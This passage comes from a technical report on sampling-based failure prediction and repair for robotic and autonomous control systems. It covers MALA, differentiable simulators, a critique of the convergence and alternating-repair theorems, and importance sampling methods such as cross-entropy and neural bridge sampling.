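Random noise helps a chain explore but keeps it from settling at the best point nearby. Dawson and Fan therefore finish some runs by *quenching*, which means dropping the noise and the acceptance test and following the gradient alone. Their example is 90 rounds of MALA followed by 10 of gradient descent. In their experience, quenching noticeably improved the final cost without making the predicted failures less diverse.

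Quenching leaves each chain near its own peak, so a population spread over several failure modes stays diverse in that sense, but the variation within each mode shrinks. For their search task, Dawson and Fan quenched for 25 rounds of 10 steps with h = 0.01. On a standard normal target, that would reduce the population's spread to 8% of its original size. A quenched population therefore provides typical bad cases but shows little about how far each kind of failure extends.

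In *RADIUM*, only the gradient-based version includes quenching, so part of any advantage it has over the gradient-free version may come from quenching rather than better sampling.

### Where the gradients come from

MALA needs the gradient of log π(y). The prior term is easy to differentiate, but the cost term is harder because J comes from a simulation with hundreds of time steps. A *differentiable simulator* computes the gradient of J along with J itself.

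Suppose the system has state s at time t, such as a drone's position and speed. A renderer turns s into a camera image o, the control policy turns o into an action u, and the dynamics f turn s, u and the disturbance y into the next state. Let D_t be the rate at which the state at time t changes with y. The chain rule of calculus gives

D_(t+1) = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂u · ∂u/∂o · ∂o/∂s) D_t

A stronger gust pushes the drone directly (the first term) and also affects the next time step, because the drone starts that step from a different position (∂f/∂s). The long product accounts for the camera. The drone sees a different image from its new position, so it steers differently. The program starts from D_0 = 0, works through all the time steps, and combines the results with the slope of J.

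Engineers write the simulator in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, which records the calculation and then works backwards through it to compute all the slopes at once. Estimating the slopes by changing one number at a time would take 1,281 runs for the wind field. When the simulator must solve an equation at each step, as in many models of robotic manipulation, Dawson and colleagues recommend differentiating the equation, because differentiating the solver's iterations usually gives poor gradients.

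The backward pass has a cost, which Dawson and colleagues measured over 100 runs per task:

| Task | Run without gradient (s) | Run with gradient (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping with a depth camera | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 1.1 |
| Formation of 10 drones | 0.628 | 0.714 | 1.1 |
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 0.0107 | 0.0136 | 1.3 |
| Search, 12 seekers and 20 hiders | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 2.3 |
| Highway driving with a camera | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
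| Intersection with a camera | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 |
| Drone with a camera, dynamic version | 0.39 | 1.83 | 4.7 |

The ratios for the fastest tasks are rough because the times varied a lot from run to run, but computing a gradient never took as long as five plain runs. MALA is faster overall if it needs few enough steps to offset the extra time per step, a question the repair experiments address.

Finding a simulator that returns derivatives is a bigger obstacle than running time. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists several, including Brax, DiffTaichi, a version of MuJoCo, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton. When Dawson and colleagues wrote *RADIUM*, they found no ready-made environment that combined differentiable physics with differentiable rendering, so they built their own. An engineer with an old or commercial simulator may have to use the random walk.

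### Why contact and occlusion spoil them

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. If a drone clears a wall by a millimetre, a tiny change still leaves it clear of the wall, so the gradient does not reflect the crash that a slightly larger change would cause.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analyse this problem for methods that improve a policy by averaging gradients over noisy runs. Their simplest example is a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Averaged over standard normal noise, the cost rises smoothly, with a slope of about 0.4 at the threshold. But the gradient in each run is 0, so the average gradient is also 0. The variance between runs, the usual check, is 0 too, so it does not reveal the error.

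Many simulators use steep ramps instead of true jumps, but the benefit is limited. With a ramp 0.001 wide, about one run in 2,500 lands on it and returns a slope of 1,000, while the rest return 0. About two-thirds of 1,000-run batches miss the ramp entirely.

When contact is stiff, the gradients are correct but vary greatly. In one experiment by Suh and colleagues, one block pushes another towards a goal, and a spring models the contact. Gradients from the simulator worked better than estimates based only on objective values when the spring was soft (stiffness 10), and worse when it was stiff (1,000). Chaotic motion has a similar effect because small changes compound. If each time step multiplies an earlier deviation by 1.5, the gradient after 50 steps is over 600 million.

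These examples may overstate the problem for ordinary robots. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed that agreement between runs can be misleading. But on standard robotics tasks, they got strong results just by weighting the two kinds of estimate according to their variance, without testing for jumps.

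Bad gradients also do less harm in failure sampling, because MALA's acceptance test uses the actual cost and usually rejects the bad proposals they produce. At a stiff contact with a slope of 1,000 and h = 0.1, MALA would propose a point 100 units away and almost certainly reject it. These rejections slow the chain but don't change its target distribution. Where the cost is flat, only the prior's gradient steers the proposals, and it points back towards ordinary conditions. Quenching has no acceptance test to reject the bad moves that bad gradients produce.

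Cameras add *occlusion*, where one object hides another. A pixel's colour changes abruptly when an object's edge crosses it. Dawson and colleagues suggest that this is why plain gradient descent did no better than gradient-free search on their camera tasks, and they credit the acceptance test for some of MALA's better results. They also note that blurring the scene makes the gradients smoother. But the sampler then explores the failures of a system with blurred vision, which may differ slightly from those of the original system.

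### The convergence theorem

Detailed balance guarantees convergence without saying how long it takes. Dawson and Fan give a theorem that does, built on the work of Ma and colleagues. It makes three assumptions:

- The gradient of the cost J changes by at most L per unit of distance. (L is the *smoothness constant*, and a small L means a gently curving cost.)
- Outside a ball of radius R, the prior is *strongly log-concave*: its log density curves downwards at least as sharply as −m‖y‖²/2. A normal prior with standard deviation σ has m = 1/σ². The paper writes "convex" here, but the logarithm of a bell curve is a downward parabola, which is concave.
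- m is greater than L.

Under these conditions, MALA with a suitable step size gets within ε of the target in *total variation*, the largest error in the probability of any event. The number of steps this takes grows as d² ln(1/ε), where d is the number of dimensions. The proof uses the fact that the cost function can bend the log density upwards by at most L, while the prior bends it downwards by at least m. Far from the centre the prior dominates, and a chain that moves there soon returns.

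Growth with the square of the dimension sounds reassuring, but the short statement hides the constants. The full bound in the proof is proportional to

e^(40LR²) · L^(3/2) / (m − L)^(5/2) · d^(1/2) · (d ln(L/(m − L)) + ln(1/ε))^(3/2)

With L = R = 1, the first factor alone is about 2 × 10^17. At a million steps per second, that many steps would take more than 7,000 years. Ma and colleagues state that the total is polynomial in d only if LR² grows no faster than the logarithm of d.

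This upper bound is too loose for engineers to estimate running times from it, and its size doesn't mean that MALA is slow. For a target made of two equal bell curves, with standard deviation 1 and centres at −3 and 3, Ma and colleagues' version of the bound has L = 8 and R of at least 0.59, so the exponential factor is about 10^48. A standard estimate for crossing a valley suggests that MALA with h = 0.1 would cross between the two peaks about once in 1,400 steps.

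The condition that m exceeds L is a bigger problem. With a normal prior, the prior's downward curvature exceeds the cost's upward curvature everywhere, not just far out, so R can be zero and the exponential factor disappears. But the exponential form then has exactly one peak, so the theorem guarantees fast sampling when there is only one failure mode to find. It can have several separate modes only if the prior is less well behaved inside the ball, and then the exponential factor returns.

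Engineers would also struggle to check the condition, because L depends on the sharpest bend in the cost over all possible disturbances, and they can't get that directly from a simulator. Dawson and Fan say that the smoothness assumption is hard to verify in general but holds for most of their experiments. Their power-grid cost is an exception. It contains a hinge whose slope jumps to 100 when a limit is exceeded, so no finite L exists. They also name smoothed uniform priors as an easy case for the assumption about the prior. But if such a prior is smoothed one coordinate at a time, it can still be flat along the other coordinates at points far out along one, so no ball of any radius satisfies the assumption.

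Dawson and Fan also make a small mistake in defining L. They define it for the cost alone, whereas Ma and colleagues define it for the whole log target, including the prior. For the drone with J = 3y, the cost is linear, so L is 0 and the printed bound contains the logarithm of zero. Including the prior's curvature in L would fix this but make the exponent larger.

The theorem doesn't support Dawson and Fan's conclusion that their method finds more accurate failure predictions than gradient-free methods for the same number of samples, because an upper limit on the steps MALA needs doesn't show how many a random walk needs. Ma and colleagues compared sampling with optimisation, and proved that any optimiser of a broad class can need exponentially many steps to find the lowest point of some functions of this kind. The example with 1,280 coordinates shows a large advantage for gradients, but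 only on a simple target. For real simulators, the case for gradients has to rest on experiments.

Those experiments are far from the theorem's conditions. For the drone formation, d² is about 1.6 million, whereas Dawson and Fan ran 50 rounds of 5 steps with h = 0.001. On a target like the one-sided drone's, 250 such steps would move a chain 22% of the way from the prior's centre to the target's. The formation cost may be much steeper, which would move the chains faster, so their samples may still have been good, although the theorem doesn't establish this.

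### How a chain can miss a failure mode

A single chain that settles near the threshold at 3 on the steep two-sided drone target never visits the negative side, where a third of the failures are. This can't be detected from the chain's output, which matches what a good chain would produce. The acceptance rate is healthy, the average soon stops changing, and about 68% of the samples are failures, which is also the correct figure for the whole target.

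Even a sampler with a total variation error of only 0.05 can leave out a failure mode entirely if that mode has less than 5% of the target's probability. That mode could matter most to a designer, for example because it is the only one that kills someone.

Dawson and Fan take the usual precaution of running several chains from different starting points. The standard diagnostic, *R-hat*, compares the spread across all the chains with the spread within each one, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. If some chains sit near 3 and others near −3.2, R-hat is far above 1, which indicates that the chains are not mixing. If every chain has ended up near 3, R-hat is close to 1 even though they have all missed the region near −3.2.

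A small number of chains can also miss failure modes. Dawson and Fan used populations of 5 or 10 chains. Even if every chain gave a perfect, independent sample, a population of 10 would miss a mode that accounts for a tenth of all failures about 35% of the time, and a population of 5 would miss it about 59% of the time. Pooling samples from several rounds helps only if the chains move between modes.

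The more informative check is to compare the predictions with random draws made independently of the chains, as Dawson and Fan did with 100,000 random disturbances. These draws can't get stuck in one mode, so any bad outcome that the predictions don't cover suggests that the chains missed a mode. Random draws can still miss rare failures, however. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appears in 100,000 draws could still have a probability of 0.00003. The test set in *RADIUM* had only 1,000 draws, so it would miss the drone's second weakness (probability 0.0007) half the time.

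For rarer failures, engineers can test the sampler. They can add an artificial failure to the simulator, at a chosen place and with a known probability, and count how many chains find it. They can also start some chains at failures known from earlier designs or from a hand-made list, and check whether the other chains reach them. A sampler that misses the artificial failure has probably missed real ones too. Finding it is weaker evidence that the sampler has found the real failures, because those may be harder to reach.

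## How predicted failures are turned into design changes

The sampler produces a list of disturbances that cause the current design to fail. Engineers could use this list to redesign the system by hand, but Dawson and Fan automate this step by treating the design as a second unknown and sampling it in the same way as the disturbances.

### A distribution over designs

Call the predicted failures y₁ to yₙ. The *excess cost* of a design x under the failure yᵢ is [J(x, yᵢ) − J*]₊, the amount by which the run exceeds the threshold, or zero if the run now passes. Dawson and colleagues give each design the weight

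p(x) · exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ [J(x, yᵢ) − J*]₊)

This is the pseudo-posterior for designs. It favours designs that have a high prior p(x) and a low average excess under the predicted failures.

Dawson and Fan use a prior probability over designs to express constraints, by giving infeasible designs a low probability, though they acknowledge that it may seem odd to assign a probability to something engineers choose. In their power-grid task, the prior is uniform between each generator's limits. *RADIUM* centres the prior on an existing design x₀ so that the repair stays close to a controller that already works most of the time.

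If the prior is normal with standard deviation σ, taking the logarithm shows that the most probable design is the one that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [J(x, yᵢ) − J*]₊ + ‖x − x₀‖² / (2σ²)

Minimising this expression is equivalent to regularised retraining, as Dawson and colleagues point out. The first term is the average loss on a training set of failures, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They sample designs instead of just minimising the expression because, they report, the added diversity gave better controllers.

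They also describe the distribution as a posterior given that no failure occurs in the predicted scenarios, but the factor 1/n distinguishes it from an ordinary posterior. In an ordinary posterior, each independent observation contributes its own factor, so enough data outweighs the prior. Here the exponent is an average, so ten thousand failures count no more against the prior than ten do. The value of σ therefore limits how far the repair can go, however much the engineers test. Averaging also gives the same score to a design that fails one scenario in ten by 10 units and a design that fails all ten by 1 unit.

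### A margin for the drone

Suppose the engineers can give the drone a margin x, so that it fails only in gusts above 3 + x. The cost is J = y − x, with J* = 3, and the original drone has x = 0. The sampler has predicted three failures, at gusts of 3.2, 3.5 and 4.0. With the plain hinge, their average excess is

([0.2 − x]₊ + [0.5 − x]₊ + [1.0 − x]₊) / 3

If the prior on x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it adds a penalty of x²/2. Adding margin lowers the average excess at a rate of 1/3 for each gust that is still too strong for the drone, and raises the penalty at a rate of x. Between 0.2 and 0.5, two gusts are still too strong, so the excess falls at a rate of 2/3, faster than the penalty grows. Above 0.5, only one gust is, and the excess falls at a rate of 1/3, slower than the penalty grows. The most probable repair is therefore x = 0.5.

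The failure probability falls from 0.00135 to 0.00023, although the gust of 4.0 still pushes the drone off course. If the prior has a standard deviation of 2, the penalty is x²/8 and grows a quarter as fast. The most probable repair is then x = 1, which keeps the drone on course in all three gusts and lowers the failure probability to 0.00003. The sevenfold difference in failure probability comes entirely from the prior, because the predicted failures are the same in both cases.

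The smooth unit in the published formula gives slightly more margin because it keeps rewarding a design slightly beyond the point where it passes. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives x = 0.77 instead of 0.5. The 2023 formula uses the average cost with no threshold, so it rewards extra margin at the same rate however large the margin gets. For this drone, the most probable repair under the 2023 formula is x = 1, whichever failures the sampler predicts.

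A random draw from the distribution can be much worse than its most probable point. With the plain hinge and a standard deviation of 1, 26% of draws have a negative margin, which means the drone is weaker than the original. That share falls below one in a thousand if J and J* are both ten times larger. The problem is worse when the design is a neural network, because it has so many parameters. Dawson and colleagues repair driving controllers that have about 64,000 weights, and a draw from a normal prior over that many weights lies about 253σ from the starting network. Unless σ is very small, most draws would be useless as controllers.

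### Why predicted failures go stale

With x = 1, the drone passes all three predicted gusts but still fails in gusts above 4. An engineer who tested it only on those three gusts, which were predicted for the old design, would record no failures. Dawson and colleagues call failures predicted for an old design stale, and warn that they can lead to overconfidence if a system passes every known failure but remains vulnerable to others.

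A repair can also create failures. Suppose the earlier drone that also fails in gusts below −3.2 can gain margin on the positive side only by tilting into the wind. A tilt of x raises the upper limit to 3 + x, but it also raises the lower limit to −3.2 + x. Retraining on the gusts of 3.2, 3.5 and 4.0 with the wider prior again gives x = 1. The drone now passes all three but fails in any gust below −2.2, so its failure probability rises from 0.0020 to 0.0139, nearly seven times the original value. The best possible tilt, 0.1, would lower the original probability only to 0.0019.

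The engineers therefore need to search for failures again after each repair. In this example, nearly all the new failures would lie on the negative side, and a repair based on those alone would tilt the drone back, perhaps too far. If this continues, each repair can undo the previous one.

### The alternating algorithm

Both versions of the algorithm alternate between a *repair step*, which samples designs given the current failures, and an *attack step*, which samples failures given the current designs. They keep a population of each:

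1. Draw the first designs and disturbances from their priors. Most of these disturbances are ordinary conditions that cause no failure.
2. At the start of each round, set the tempering factor λ, which rises towards 1 over the rounds.
3. Move every design by several MCMC steps towards the pseudo-posterior for designs, with the exponent multiplied by λ.
4. Move every disturbance by several MCMC steps towards the failure pseudo-posterior, again with λ in the exponent.
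5. After the last round, return the design with the highest weight under the repair distribution, together with the final set of failures.

As λ rises, the attack moves on to rarer conditions, against designs that have already improved.

The 2023 and 2024 versions differ mainly in their targets:

| | Dawson and Fan, 2023 | Dawson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair exponent | −λ × average cost | −λ × average excess over J* |
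| Attack exponent | λ × lowest cost that any current design achieves | −λ × shortfall below J*, averaged over the current designs |
| Population sizes | may differ | equal |
| Tempering | optional | built in |

The 2023 and 2024 attack exponents lead to different searches. In the 2023 pseudocode, a disturbance scores well only if it is costly for every design in the population. If half the drone designs withstand gusts from the left and the other half withstand gusts from the right, no gust scores well, even though any single drone the engineers build will be vulnerable from one side. The text accompanying the pseudocode instead describes an attack on the one design that does best against all current failures, which would avoid this problem. The 2024 version averages over the designs, so a disturbance that defeats only some of them still receives a partial score. Dawson and colleagues chose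 averaging because it makes the distribution smoother.

The 2023 version's table of settings lists λ as e^(−5i), which shrinks with each round, but the algorithm requires λ to rise. The entry is presumably a misprint for a schedule like the 2024 one.

Step 5 chooses the final design by ranking the designs on their performance against predicted failures, which in the 2023 pseudocode come from the second-to-last round. The winner's score on those failures is biased in its favour, so measuring its performance fairly requires a separate test on new disturbances.

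The number of simulations grows quickly because scoring one design takes a run against every current failure, and scoring one disturbance takes a run against every current design. The 2023 search task used 10 designs, 10 failures, 10 MCMC steps per half-round and 100 rounds, which required about 200,000 simulations. Measuring the failure probability of the original drone to within 10% took 74,000 simulations.

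### What conditioning on failure hides

Repeated attacks solve the problem of stale failures but introduce another one. Suppose the attack step returns a large sample from the current drone's exact failure distribution, and the repair step then picks the most probable margin. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the first repair gives x = 0.33. The attack then returns gusts above 3.33, and the next three repairs give 0.51, 0.63 and 0.72, with the margin approaching 1.

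The margin keeps growing because every attack supplies a full set of failures, however rare failure has become. The exact failure distribution is divided by the failure probability, so the repair step responds the same way whether the drone fails once in 740 flights or once in a billion. Only the prior stops this growth. If the prior has a standard deviation of 2, the limit is x = 4. The engineers would then be designing the drone to survive gusts of 7, which it would meet about once in 800 billion flights.

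The softened attack is less extreme because it also returns passing runs. For the threshold form with a multiplier of 1, the share of failures in the sample falls from 1.7% at x = 0 to 0.1% at x = 1, which reduces the pressure to add margin. As another remedy, Dawson and Fan suggest future work on repairing the design against a mixture of predicted failures and ordinary random disturbances, which would restore some information about how often failures occur.

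### A theorem about the long run

Even if every repair and attack step samples its target perfectly, it isn't obvious what the alternation produces in the end. Dawson and colleagues address this with their Theorem 2, for a population of one design and one disturbance and with plain hinges. According to the theorem, the designs follow a distribution with density

f(x) = p(x) · E[exp(−[J* − J(x, y)]₊)] / E[exp(J(x, y) − J*)]

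where both averages are over the disturbance prior. (The published statement splits the numerator into passing and failing runs and omits the probability of passing from the first part. The formula here is the correct one from an earlier line of the proof.) For a design that never fails, the two averages are equal and the fraction is 1. For any other design the denominator is larger, so the fraction is below 1. Dawson and colleagues conclude that the alternation favours designs that avoid failure.

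The proof treats the algorithm as Gibbs sampling, an MCMC method that updates two unknowns in turn, drawing each from its distribution given the other. It then uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem to reconstruct the joint distribution from these two conditional distributions. This reconstruction works only if such a joint distribution exists. The check that follows is original to this report. It concerns the 2024 preprint of the paper, which Dawson and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025.

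Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, give the condition for two conditional distributions to fit together. They must allow the same pairs (x, y), and the ratio of their densities must split into a function of x times a function of y. The function of x must also have a finite integral. Here the density of the attack step divided by that of the repair step is

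(a term in x) × (a term in y) × exp(J(x, y) − J*)

because [J − J*]₊ − [J* − J]₊ is always equal to J − J*. The last factor splits only if J is the sum of a term in x and a term in y.

Such a cost rules out trade-offs, because moving from one design to another must change it by the same amount under every disturbance. The drone with a margin satisfies this condition, since J = y − x, but the tilting drone doesn't, because a tilt that helps against one gust hurts against the opposite one. Any design problem in which fixing one failure can worsen another also violates the condition, and alternating between attack and repair is supposed to help with those problems.

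### Two designs and two gusts

The smallest example of the problem has two drones, one weak on its left side and one on its right, and two gusts, one from each side. J − J* is +1 if the gust hits the drone's weak side, which makes the drone fail, and −1 if it hits the strong side. The two drones are equally probable under the design prior, and so are the two gusts.

In the attack step, the gust that causes a failure has weight 1 and the other has weight e^(−1), or 0.37, so the attack has a 1/1.37, or 73%, chance of picking the gust that causes a failure. The weights are reversed in the repair step, so the repair has a 27% chance of picking the drone that fails. The share of failing pairs therefore alternates between 73% after each attack step and 27% after each repair step.

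A single joint distribution would give failing pairs one fixed probability, so no joint distribution can describe both conditionals. Arnold and colleagues note that simulating an incompatible pair of conditionals gives different joint distributions depending on which variable is sampled first. They write, "Compatibility must therefore be checked before we crank up our Gibbs algorithms." *Listening to the Noise* (2024), which describes an alternating sampler for removing noise from data, restates the compatibility condition and applies it to its own two conditionals. The proof of Theorem 2 does not check whether its conditionals are compatible.

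A further sign of the error is that the probabilities of the four pairs of drone and gust should add up to 1, but the joint density in the proof gives a total of 0.44. Part of the gap arises because the proof omits the normalising constant of the repair step, which depends on the disturbance. Including it raises the total to 0.65, which is still below 1 because the joint distribution doesn't exist.

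### What survives of the theorem

Sampling alternately from incompatible conditional distributions can still converge. Rendsburg, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors*, call this *pseudo-Gibbs sampling*, and its long-run distribution is a compromise between the two conditionals. *The Multiple Quantile Graphical Model* (2016) includes a lemma that if the conditionals are positive everywhere, the long-run distribution exists, is unique and depends on the order of the updates. Positivity isn't enough when the variables have an unbounded range. For example, if each variable is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the current value of the other, the chain is a random walk and never converges.

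The repair algorithm's chain converges to a single long-run distribution if the cost J never differs from J* by more than a fixed amount c. The attack density is then at least e^(−c) times the disturbance prior, whatever the current design. Each attack step therefore has at least an e^(−c) chance of drawing a disturbance independently of the design, and over many steps these draws remove the effect of the chain's starting point. In the example with two drones, c is 1, so the chance is at least 37%.

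Part of the theorem's conclusion about safe designs also holds. Rendsburg and colleagues show that, for alternating samplers, the long-run distribution of one variable is a mixture of its conditional distributions. Here, the long-run distribution of designs is a mixture of repair distributions, one for each disturbance, weighted by how often the attack produces that disturbance. A design that never fails has no excess cost, so every repair distribution gives it the highest possible weight relative to its prior probability. Its long-run probability is therefore at least as high as its prior probability, and no other design's probability is multiplied by a larger factor.

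But the alternation need not favour the design with the lower failure probability when every design sometimes fails. Take two drones that are equally probable under the prior, and two kinds of weather, rare (1%) and common (99%):

| | J − J* in rare weather | J − J* in common weather | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | +3 | −10 | 1% |
| Drone B | −1 | +0.5 | 99% |

When the current design is A, the attack almost always returns the rare weather, and the repair then switches to B 95% of the time. When the current design is B, the attack returns the common weather, but B fails there by so little that the repair switches to A only 62% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends 60% of its time on B, the drone that fails on 99% of flights. The theorem's formula, rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1, gives 92%. The margin grew without regard to rarity because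 of the same weakness, which is that the repair gets information about how severe a design's failures are but little about how often they happen.

Where the cost splits into two terms, the missing factor only changes a constant, and the formula is correct after rescaling. However, it can still produce very little repair. For the drone with a margin and a prior standard deviation of 1, it gives an average margin of 0.05, and 48% of designs are weaker than the original, compared with 50% under the prior. Most of the attack samples are ordinary gusts, so the repair step has almost nothing to repair. If J and J* are ten times larger, the average margin rises to about 3.6. An engineer could therefore get almost no repair or an excessive one for the same drone just by changing the units of the cost.

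In practice, the algorithm uses several designs and failures at once, runs for a limited number of rounds, and returns its best-scoring design instead of a random one. The theorem covers none of this, so its flaw doesn't show that the method works badly. Evidence that the repaired designs are better has to come from tests.

### What a redesign should aim for

The papers define the goal of redesign in several ways. *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling*, a set of seminar slides by Fan and Dawson, begins with a *min-max* problem, which is to choose the design whose highest cost under any disturbance is lowest. It then recasts the problem as a search for a Nash equilibrium between a designer, who minimises the average cost, and an adversary, who looks for the highest cost. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. With two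 drones that each have a weak side, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because either the designer or the adversary can always gain by switching.

Dawson and colleagues define repair as finding the nearest design whose average cost is at most J*. Taken literally, this definition means the original drone would need no repair, because its average cost is 0, below the threshold of 3. Their algorithm is more demanding than the definition because it averages over predicted failures instead of ordinary conditions.

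A small example shows how much the choice of aim can matter. Three candidate drones have the following costs, with a failure threshold of 3:

| Drone | Cost when it passes | Cost when it fails | Failure probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 | 1% | 1.03 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 0.1% | 2.01 |
| R | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5% | 2.55 |

Average-case design picks P, because P performs best on ordinary flights and fails too rarely to affect the average much. Domain randomisation, in which engineers train a controller on random draws from the disturbance prior, also aims for the best average performance. Min-max design picks R, whose worst flight is the least bad, although R fails most often. The repair rule would also pick R if each drone had to face its own exact failures, since the average excess is 1 for P, 7 for Q and 0.5 for R. Only an engineer who compares failure probabilities picks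 Q.

Which design is better depends on whether some failures are worse than others. If a cost of 10 destroys the drone and a cost of 3.5 only sends it slightly off course, R may well be better. If every run above the threshold is equally unacceptable, Q is better, and min-max design and the repair rule both favor the wrong design.

In *reliability-based design optimisation*, a standard approach in structural engineering, engineers look for the lowest-cost design whose failure probability stays within a fixed limit. If the limit is one in 10,000 and cost increases with margin, the answer for the original drone is x = 0.72, the smallest x for which the probability of a gust above 3 + x is at most 0.0001. This answer doesn't depend on the units of the cost or on a prior over designs, but the engineers still have to choose the limit and trust the disturbance model.

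The repair step can compare two designs on ten predicted failures with twenty runs, but checking whether a single design's failure probability is within a limit of one in 10,000 takes far more computation. Plain Monte Carlo testing needs about a million runs for a 10% relative error, and an optimiser has to repeat the check for every design it considers.

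## Simulation experiments that estimate the probability of failure

Most attempts to estimate a failure probability with fewer runs than plain testing use importance sampling.

### Importance sampling on the gust example

The tester draws N disturbances from a *proposal distribution* q(y) instead of the prior p(y), simulates each one, and computes

estimated p = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[J(x, yᵢ) > J*] · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

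A passing run counts as zero, and a failing run has a small weight if its disturbance is more common under the proposal than in reality. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failure.

For the drone that fails in gusts above 3, a natural proposal is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About half of its draws are failures, and the weight of a gust y is exp(4.5 − 3y). Suppose the tester draws gusts of 2.1, 2.8, 3.1 and 3.8. The drone withstands the first two, so they count as zero. The gust of 3.1 has a weight of 0.0082 and the gust of 3.8 a weight of 0.0010. Adding these and dividing by four gives an estimate of 0.0023, which is the same order of magnitude as the true value of 0.00135. Four plain runs would almost certainly have produced no failures. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 340 runs with this proposal, compared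 with 74,000 for plain testing.

The choice of proposal determines the saving through the variance of the estimate:

variance = (1/N) · [∫ 1[J(x, y) > J*] · p(y)²/q(y) dy − p²]

The integral is at least p², and it equals p² only when q is the exact failure distribution, which gives every run the same weight. If the system fails in a region where the proposal q(y) is tiny but p(y) is not, the ratio p(y)²/q(y) is very large there, and the variance can be far higher than with plain testing.

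### Why the weights degenerate in high dimension

When a disturbance has many independent coordinates, its weight is a product with one factor for each, so small mismatches between the proposal and the true distribution multiply. Suppose the drone's disturbance also includes coordinates that don't affect failure, such as the brightness of each light below the drone. Each follows a standard normal distribution, but the proposal gives them a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. With 100 such coordinates, the number of runs needed for a 10% error rises from 340 to about 1,900. With 500 it rises to about 920,000, 12 times as many as plain testing requires, and with 1,280 to about 140 billion.

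This happens because a few runs carry almost all of the weight. A small sample usually contains none of them, so the estimate tends to be too low, and then jumps when one appears.

### Learning the proposal: the cross-entropy method

Nobody knows the best proposal in advance, so adaptive methods learn one from the simulator. The *cross-entropy method* searches a family of distributions with adjustable parameters for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the exact failure distribution. For a normal proposal with a fixed spread, that member is centred at the average failing gust, 3.28.

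The tester has no failing gusts to average at the start, so the method moves towards them in rounds. If it keeps the worst 10% of runs in each round, it starts by drawing gusts from the prior, keeping those above 1.28, and moving the centre of the sampling distribution to their average, 1.75. In the second round, slightly more than 10% of the gusts exceed 3, the failure threshold. The method can now keep only failures, reweight them to match the prior, and move the centre to their weighted average, 3.28.

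*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies this to driving programs on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California, where the car under test shares the road with five others. The disturbance has about 500 dimensions: the starting position, angle and speed of the vehicles, plus 404 weights of a neural network that drives the other cars and that the researchers trained on recorded traffic. The safety measure is the shortest time to collision during a run, and the run fails if this falls below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

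To keep the importance weights stable in so many dimensions, O'Kelly and colleagues let the proposal shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01 and did not let it change the spread. Under the learned proposal, the other vehicles still boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The proposal also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gave sideswipes a lower value than front or rear collisions.

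For a policy that drives mainly by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, 100,000 runs from the learned proposal gave an estimated failure probability of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1, and a reference test of 1.3 million plain runs gave 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. The learned proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

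That comparison leaves out the runs used for learning. The method used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to find its proposal, which brought the total to 600,000. Plain testing with 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 in a million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate, and would also have been more precise at the other three thresholds in the same table. The method compared better with plain testing on a camera-based policy, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. The researchers used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the estimate. At the strictest threshold the standard error was 1.8 in 100,000, whereas plain testing with all 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 3.9 in 100,000.

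The cross-entropy estimates are a reason for caution because they are below the best plain estimates in seven of the eight comparisons across the two policies and their thresholds. The widest gaps are 108 against 133 failures in 100,000 for the lidar policy and 19 against 43 for the camera policy, each a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons are not independent, since runs that fail at a strict threshold also fail at a looser one, so chance could explain the pattern, but degenerate weights would also produce it.

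### Moving in stages: neural bridge sampling

Another way to reach a rare event is to break its probability into factors that are not rare. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this with the threshold form and its plain hinge, p(y) · exp(−β[J* − J(x, y)]₊). As in tempering, the multiplier β starts at 0, but it can rise well above 1, which brings the target closer to the exact failure distribution. Write Zₖ for the normalising constant at stage k, with Z₀ = 1 for the prior. Then

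p = (Z₁/Z₀) · (Z₂/Z₁) · … · (share of failures at the last stage)

For the one-sided drone with β = 1, 3 and 10, the three ratios are 0.082, 0.085 and 0.285, and 68.5% of the samples at the last stage are failures. Multiplying these four factors gives a failure probability of 0.00135, or about one in 740, yet each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs.

The algorithm carries a population of samples through the stages in a loop:

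1. It chooses the next β so that the new ratio does not fall below a set value.
2. It resamples the population by weight and moves each sample with several Hamiltonian Monte Carlo steps, which use the gradient of J.
3. It estimates the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ by *bridge sampling*, from samples of both stages.
4. It stops once a large enough share of the population fails.

Bridge sampling places a third density between two neighbouring stages, here the geometric mean of the two. If πₖ is the density at stage k before normalising, the estimate is

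Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (average of √(πₖ/πₖ₋₁) over stage k − 1) / (average of √(πₖ₋₁/πₖ) over stage k)

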